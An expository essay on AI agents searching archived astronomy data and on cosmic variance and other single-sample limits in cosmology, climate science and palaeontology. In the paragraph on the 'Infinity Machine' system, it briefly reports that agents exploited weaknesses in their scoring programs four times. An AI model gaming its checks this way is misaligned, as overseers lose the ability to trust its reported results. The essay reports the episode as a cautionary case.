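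Researchers are already using agents for new work on archived data. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) searched 722,273 archived VLA images for possible signs of alien technology. One AI system helped write the code and text, and a second reviewed both. The code is public so that others can repeat the analysis. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) lets agents write their own tools for analysing archived X-ray data. Software scans each tool for phrases that tend to accompany invented values, a model from another company reviews the code, and a person decides whether to adopt the tool.

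Planet searches provide the clearest cases so far of agents making findings that others could check. In September 2026 Pavlo Rabtsevych, an AI specialist with no formal training in astronomy, asked Claude Code to search TESS data on more than 120,000 stars. UA.News' *Claude AI model finds two exoplanet candidates for specialist in Spain* reports that in about two weeks Claude Code found two repeating signals from one star 116 light-years away. The same signals appeared in data from 2018 and 2020, and TESS astronomers added them to the official list of candidates after their own analysis. Cybernews' *Claude Code may have found a planet hiding in NASA's data* says NASA has scheduled follow-up observations.

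OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* (2026) describes a similar search by one of the company's engineers. His program flagged more than 200 signals among about 100,000 Kepler stars. Ten were known planets, and an astronomer at the SETI Institute independently found two of the new signals, which makes it more likely that the dips are real. Neither search has yet produced a confirmed planet, and OpenAI says that confirming what caused its signals could take months or years.

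Agents that control a telescope can collect some of the follow-up data themselves. China's Xingyu telescope uses an AI agent to plan observations, analyse the results and adjust the plan. *Китайский телескоп с ИИ-агентом вошёл в отчёт Стэнфорда* (2026) reports that it found eight supernova candidates and that later observations had confirmed two, although a subheading credits it with discovering eight supernovae. Conventional automated surveys also find supernovae, so the two confirmed discoveries do not show what the agent added.

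A system that worked on both mathematics and astronomy shows why verification matters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports four advances on open problems in quantum information, each checked by a program that the agent proposing the solution had not written. The system also spent about $58 searching TESS data and found one planet candidate, still unconfirmed, with a signal only about three times the typical noise. Ganesan hid later TESS observations from the agents and used them to test whether the dips in brightness continued. This precaution was sensible because the agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring programs four times during the project.

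AI searches can also create more work for astronomers. Michelle Kunimoto, a planet researcher at the University of British Columbia whose software Rabtsevych used, warned that AI tools had brought many more papers with poor candidates, from people who did not always understand the methods or know how to check the results. Agents could do some of the first checks, such as looking for a nearby star that might have caused the dip. The candidates that pass will still need telescope time, which already falls short of demand.

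## One observable universe and one Earth history

More telescope time would eventually settle most of those planet candidates. Some questions stay open because there is only one case to study, or a handful, and measuring the same case more precisely does not add another. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty *sample variance*, and cosmologists call it *cosmic variance* when the single case is the observable universe.

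### The error that a perfect telescope would leave

The cosmic microwave background (CMB) is light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when the universe became transparent. Its temperature is nearly the same in every direction, with variations of around one part in 100,000. Cosmological theories predict how strong these variations should typically be at each angular size, but not where the warm and cool spots should be. In these theories, our sky is one random draw from many possible skies.

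To test a theory, cosmologists write the map as a sum of wave patterns, grouped by a whole number l, the *multipole*. Each multipole has 2l + 1 independent patterns, with spots about 180°/l across. The average of their squared strengths is the measured power at that multipole.

*From Primordial Quantum Fluctuations to the Anisotropies of the Cosmic Microwave Background* derives the error of this average. If a strength a follows a bell curve with variance 1, then a² averages 1 and a⁴ averages 3, so the variance of a² is 3 − 1² = 2. Averaging 2l + 1 independent values divides that variance by 2l + 1. The Milky Way also hides part of the CMB, and if only a fraction f of the sky is usable, the error grows to roughly

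fractional error of the power = √(2 / ((2l + 1) × f)).

| Multipole l | Size of the spots | Patterns | Error, full sky | Error, 57% of the sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90° | 5 | 63% | 84% |
| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% | 41% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3% | 4% |

The formula has no term for the telescope, so even a perfect instrument would measure the power at l = 2, known as the quadrupole, with an error of 63%.

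### How much Planck left to measure

NASA's COBE satellite, which first detected the variations, reached this limit only for multipoles up to about 20, according to *The Cosmic Microwave Background Anisotropy Experiments*. The European satellite Planck scanned the sky from 2009 to 2013. In *Planck 2018 results. I. Overview and the cosmological legacy of Planck*, Aghanim, Akrami and colleagues (2018) report that sample variance, not noise, is the main source of error in its temperature measurements at every multipole below about 1,800. They consider the information in the CMB's temperature essentially exhausted at that point, if the standard cosmological model is right.

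*The information content of cosmic microwave background anisotropies* (Scott, Contreras and colleagues, 2016) shows that the squared signal-to-noise ratio of all the power measurements combined is half the number of patterns measured. Planck's temperature data are equivalent to about 1.43 million patterns, compared with 150,000 for its predecessor, WMAP. A perfect map of the whole sky up to multipole l = 1,800 would contain about 3.24 million, so even a perfect satellite would reduce the combined error over that range by only about a third.

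Better instruments could still extract more information from the CMB's polarisation. Scott and colleagues calculate that also measuring its main component would double the number of available patterns, but noise limited Planck to the equivalent of about 109,000 patterns.

### Odd features on the largest scales

Several features of the CMB look unusual, all involving the largest patterns, where cosmic variance is greatest. The quadrupole, for example, is weaker than the standard model predicts, a shortfall that would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Herold, Addison and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Full-Sky Low-Multipole Cosmic Microwave Background Temperature Anisotropy*, retested five other anomalies with maps that removed the Milky Way's glow more thoroughly, so they had to discard only 1% of the sky instead of the usual 26%.

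Two of the anomalies became much weaker. One is that temperatures at points more than 60° apart are less correlated than expected. Chance would produce this about 0.2% of the time with the usual mask, but about 6% of the time with the smaller one. The other is that the variations are stronger on one side of the sky. Two others stayed near the level that chance produces once in 370 skies: an alignment between the patterns at l = 2 and l = 3, and unusually weak variations in the northern half of the sky.

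WMAP and Planck both recorded these features. Sanyal, Aluri and Shafieloo (2026), in *Examination of frequency and scale dependence of CMB hemispherical power asymmetry*, found that the lopsidedness persists in seven maps at different frequencies and concluded that the instruments probably did not cause it. *More Than Power* (2026) finds it in the shapes of the spots as well as their strength. But both satellites observed the same sky, so their agreement is evidence against a faulty instrument and does little to show whether the sky itself is a fluke.

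Cosmologists also chose these features after seeing the map. If they had looked for 50 independent oddities, the chance of finding at least one at the 1-in-370 level would be about 13%. Herold and colleagues conclude that a rival theory would have to explain several anomalies at once, or one anomaly together with another kind of measurement.

### Ways around cosmic variance

Astronomers can reduce the problem by comparing two kinds of galaxy in the same region of space. Suppose matter there is denser than average by a random fraction δ. Massive galaxies might be overdense by 3δ and small ones by 1.5δ. The ratio of the two is 2, whatever δ is. Seljak (2008), in *Extracting primordial non-gaussianity without cosmic variance*, proposed using this ratio to test theories of the universe's first moments, some of which predict that it changes over very large distances. The remaining error comes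 mainly from the limited number of galaxies, so the method needs wide, deep surveys.

The realistic gain is modest. *Multi-tracing the primordial Universe with future surveys* (2023) forecasts that combining pairs of planned surveys would improve precision by 20% to 30%, about the same as increasing the survey volume by a factor of one and a half to two. The method works only for quantities that affect the two kinds of galaxy differently. Since δ cancels, the ratio can't be used to measure the typical size of δ.

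A more ambitious idea is to use distant galaxy clusters as mirrors. Kamionkowski and Loeb (1997), in *Getting Around Cosmic Variance*, point out that hot gas in a cluster scatters some of the CMB light that reaches it. If the cluster's own sky has a quadrupole, the scattered light becomes slightly polarised, by about

0.1 × (fraction of light scattered) × (strength of the quadrupole).

With 1% of the light scattered and a quadrupole of 15 millionths of a degree, the signal is about 15 billionths of a degree. That is hundreds of times weaker than the polarisation of the CMB, so astronomers would need very sensitive microwave telescopes and many clusters.

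The sky from nearby clusters is almost the same as ours, which makes them useful as a check. Bunn (2006), in *Probing the Universe on Gigaparsec Scales*, calculates that a few would be enough to reconstruct our own quadrupole independently. More distant clusters supply partly new information about scales comparable to l = 2 to 10, where the anomalies are. *Analysis of the Kamionkowski-Loeb method of reducing cosmic variance with CMB polarization* notes, however, that the method reduces the variance of the quadrupole as seen from far away and long ago; our own sky still has five quadrupole patterns.

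Hydrogen offers by far the most new samples. Before the first stars formed, hydrogen gas absorbed CMB light at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, which the expansion of the universe has since stretched to between about 6 and 40 metres. The farther away the gas is, the longer the observed wavelength, so a radio telescope could map the gas layer by layer. Loeb and Zaldarriaga, in *Measuring the Small-Scale Power Spectrum of Cosmic Density Fluctuations*, estimate that these layers contain up to 3 × 10¹⁶ independent samples, compared with 2 × 10⁷ for the CMB.

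Resolving all of them would take an array about as wide as the Moon. In Loeb and Zaldarriaga's estimate, the number of samples falls with the cube of the size of the finest detail resolved, so an array 100 kilometres wide would reach about 8 × 10¹¹ samples, still about 40,000 times as many as the CMB provides. But the signal's brightness is only about a thousandth of a degree, while the Milky Way's is thousands of degrees at the same wavelengths. The Earth's upper atmosphere also distorts or blocks much of the signal, so *Small-scale primordial fluctuations in the 21cm Dark Ages signal* (2019) concludes that the best hope is an array on the Moon or further away.

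The first steps are small. LuSEE-Night, a pair of crossed 6-metre antennas, will listen from the Moon's far side, which blocks radio noise from Earth, according to Infobae's *El innovador radiotelescopio que buscará señales de la Edad Oscura* (2026). Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that its lander had not launched by late October 2026 and would not launch that year. Williams (2026), in *The CosmoCube Satellite Will Listen to the Early Universe*, describes a British satellite with a similar aim that is the size of a small suitcase. Neither is an array, so neither could map the hydrogen in detail.

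Even a full lunar array would mostly add samples of small structures. Only a few structures as large as the quadrupole fit inside the observable universe, so the anomalies could remain unresolved however precisely cosmologists measured everything smaller.

### One run of the climate

Climate scientists have a similar problem with *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. They can estimate it from the historical record as

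sensitivity = F₂ × ΔT / (F − N).

Here F₂ is the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.9 watts per square metre, ΔT is the warming so far, F is the extra heating so far from all causes, and N is the part of F that still goes into warming the ocean. For the change from the late nineteenth century to the 2010s, ΔT is about 1.0 °C, F is about 2.2 watts per square metre and N is about 0.6 watts per square metre, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.4 °C.

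Even with perfect thermometers, this estimate would be inexact because the climate also warms and cools by itself. This *internal variability* arises partly because the ocean stores and releases heat irregularly, and it is the slow counterpart of the chaos that limits weather forecasts. If it added or removed 0.15 °C, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 2.1 to 2.8 °C.

The location of the warming may matter even more. For several decades the eastern tropical Pacific warmed little, which favoured low clouds that reflect sunlight. In the example, the Earth sheds an extra 1.6 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. If an unusual pattern of ocean temperatures accounts for 0.5 of those watts, the long-term sensitivity is 3.9/1.1, or about 3.5 °C. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century to find out how much of the pattern was due to chance.

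Climate modellers can rerun a simulated version of Earth's history. They start the same model 50 or 100 times with tiny differences in temperature, and the runs drift apart because internal variability differs in each. Averaging 100 runs cuts the contribution of that variability tenfold, leaving mainly the model's response to greenhouse gases. The spread among the runs also gives an idea of how far a single record can differ from the average. But if the simulated ocean varies too little, the spread will be too narrow, and scientists have only one real record to check it against.

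Older climates provide real extra cases. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was some 5 to 7 °C colder, and larger ice sheets, lower greenhouse gas levels and more dust had reduced heating by around 8 watts per square metre. The same arithmetic (with N at zero, because the ocean had time to adjust) gives a sensitivity of 2.4 to 3.4 °C. A natural swing of 0.15 °C hardly matters beside a change that large. The temperatures are hard to measure, because researchers have to infer them from ice cores and the chemistry of fossil shells, though more cores and better chemistry can reduce the error. Clouds may also respond differently in a cold world.

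Scientists can use Venus and Mars to test the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat, but neither planet has an ocean. Rocky planets around other stars might eventually provide a large enough sample. One theory predicts that planets further from their star keep more carbon dioxide in the air, because cool, wet rock removes it slowly. Testing this would require spectra of dozens of such planets, which would take a telescope like the Habitable Worlds Observatory.

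### Five extinctions and one origin of life

Palaeontologists usually count five great mass extinctions in the past 540 million years. If such events strike at random, five cases are consistent with an average rate between one every 46 million years and one every 330 million (a 95% range). The causes are even harder to separate, because an asteroid hit at the time of the most recent extinction, and enormous volcanic eruptions coincided with that one and at least two others. Better dating of rocks can show whether the eruptions began before the species disappeared, but it cannot add a sixth great extinction to the sample. Smaller extinctions offer a larger sample, but of less extreme events.

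Biologists know of only one origin of life, and they have to allow for the fact that they descend from it. Observers find life on their own planet whether life is common or extremely rare, so its presence on Earth is no evidence either way. Its early start is weak evidence that life arises easily. Suppose intelligent observers take so long to evolve that they can appear only if life begins within a planet's first 1.5 billion years. If life is rare and began at a random time in that window, it had an even chance of starting in the first 750 million years. An early start was nearly certain if life arises easily, so observing one favours that hypothesis by a factor of only two.

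Biologists would learn far more from a second origin of life. Life on Mars would count only if it began separately from life on Earth. Meteorites have carried rock between the two planets and could have carried life too, but an unfamiliar biochemistry would be strong evidence of a separate origin.

### Waiting for a supernova

No star has exploded visibly to the naked eye inside the Milky Way since 1604, and a long silence like this contains some information. If events happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn = 3.0, so a record of n years with no event gives a 95% upper limit of about

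r = 3/n.

| Event | None since | Upper limit from the 3/n rule | Rate from other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way supernova visible to the naked eye | 1604 | 0.7% a year | About 0.5% |
| Burst of neutrinos from a Milky Way supernova | About 1980, when continuous monitoring began | 6.5% a year | 1–3% |
| Eruption as large as Tambora | 1815 | 1.4% a year | 0.1–0.2% |

The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, and the true rate may be far lower, as it is for eruptions. It assumes that the rate is constant and that the event would appear in the record if it had happened. It fails for disasters that would have left nobody to keep the record, since every surviving observer sees a history without them. Craters on the Moon are a better guide to the rate of the largest impacts.

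Old archives can extend n without any waiting. Ice cores preserve volcanic ash and acid from thousands of years of eruptions, and a 10,000-year record without an event of some kind would lower the upper limit on its probability to 0.03% a year. Watching many places also helps, as with large earthquakes. Astronomers see supernovae in other galaxies every night, but they want a close one so they can detect its neutrinos, which escape from the collapsing core hours before the light does. In 1987, detectors caught about two dozen neutrinos from a star that exploded in a small neighbouring galaxy.

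Today's detectors would record thousands of neutrinos from a supernova 30,000 light-years away. At a rate of 2% a year, the chance of at least one supernova in the Milky Way in the next 30 years is 45%. To see about one a year, physicists would have to detect supernovae in galaxies some 30 million light-years away. At 1,000 times the distance, a million times fewer neutrinos would arrive per square metre, so detectors would have to be hundreds of times larger than today's to catch even a few. Detectors that large would shorten the wait, but nobody can yet afford to build them.

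### Telling permanent limits from temporary ones

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Within about 30 years astronomers were identifying chemical elements in stars from their spectra. Comte knew only methods that required a sample, and he mistook that requirement for a permanent limit. A better test of whether a limit is permanent is whether the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect instrument placed anywhere people could send it.

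| Question | What no instrument can supply | What new instruments could add |
|---|---|---|
| Is the weak quadrupole a fluke? | A second observable universe | Polarisation maps, light scattered by clusters |
| How did small structures begin? | Very little | Radio arrays on the Moon |
| How sensitive is the climate? | Another twentieth century, or measurements of the haze over Victorian cities | Records of older climates, closer monitoring of clouds and haze |
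| What causes mass extinctions? | More great extinctions | Better dates for the known ones |
| How common is life? | Nothing known | Samples from Mars, spectra of distant planets |

The pollution particles in haze reflect sunlight and hide some of the heating from greenhouse gases. Because their effect is uncertain, F, the extra heating so far, could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9 watts per square metre. That uncertainty alone gives a range of 1.7 to 4.3 °C for the estimated sensitivity. Satellites can measure today's particles, but nobody measured those of 1850. Unlike cosmic variance, that gap in the record could have been avoided at the time.
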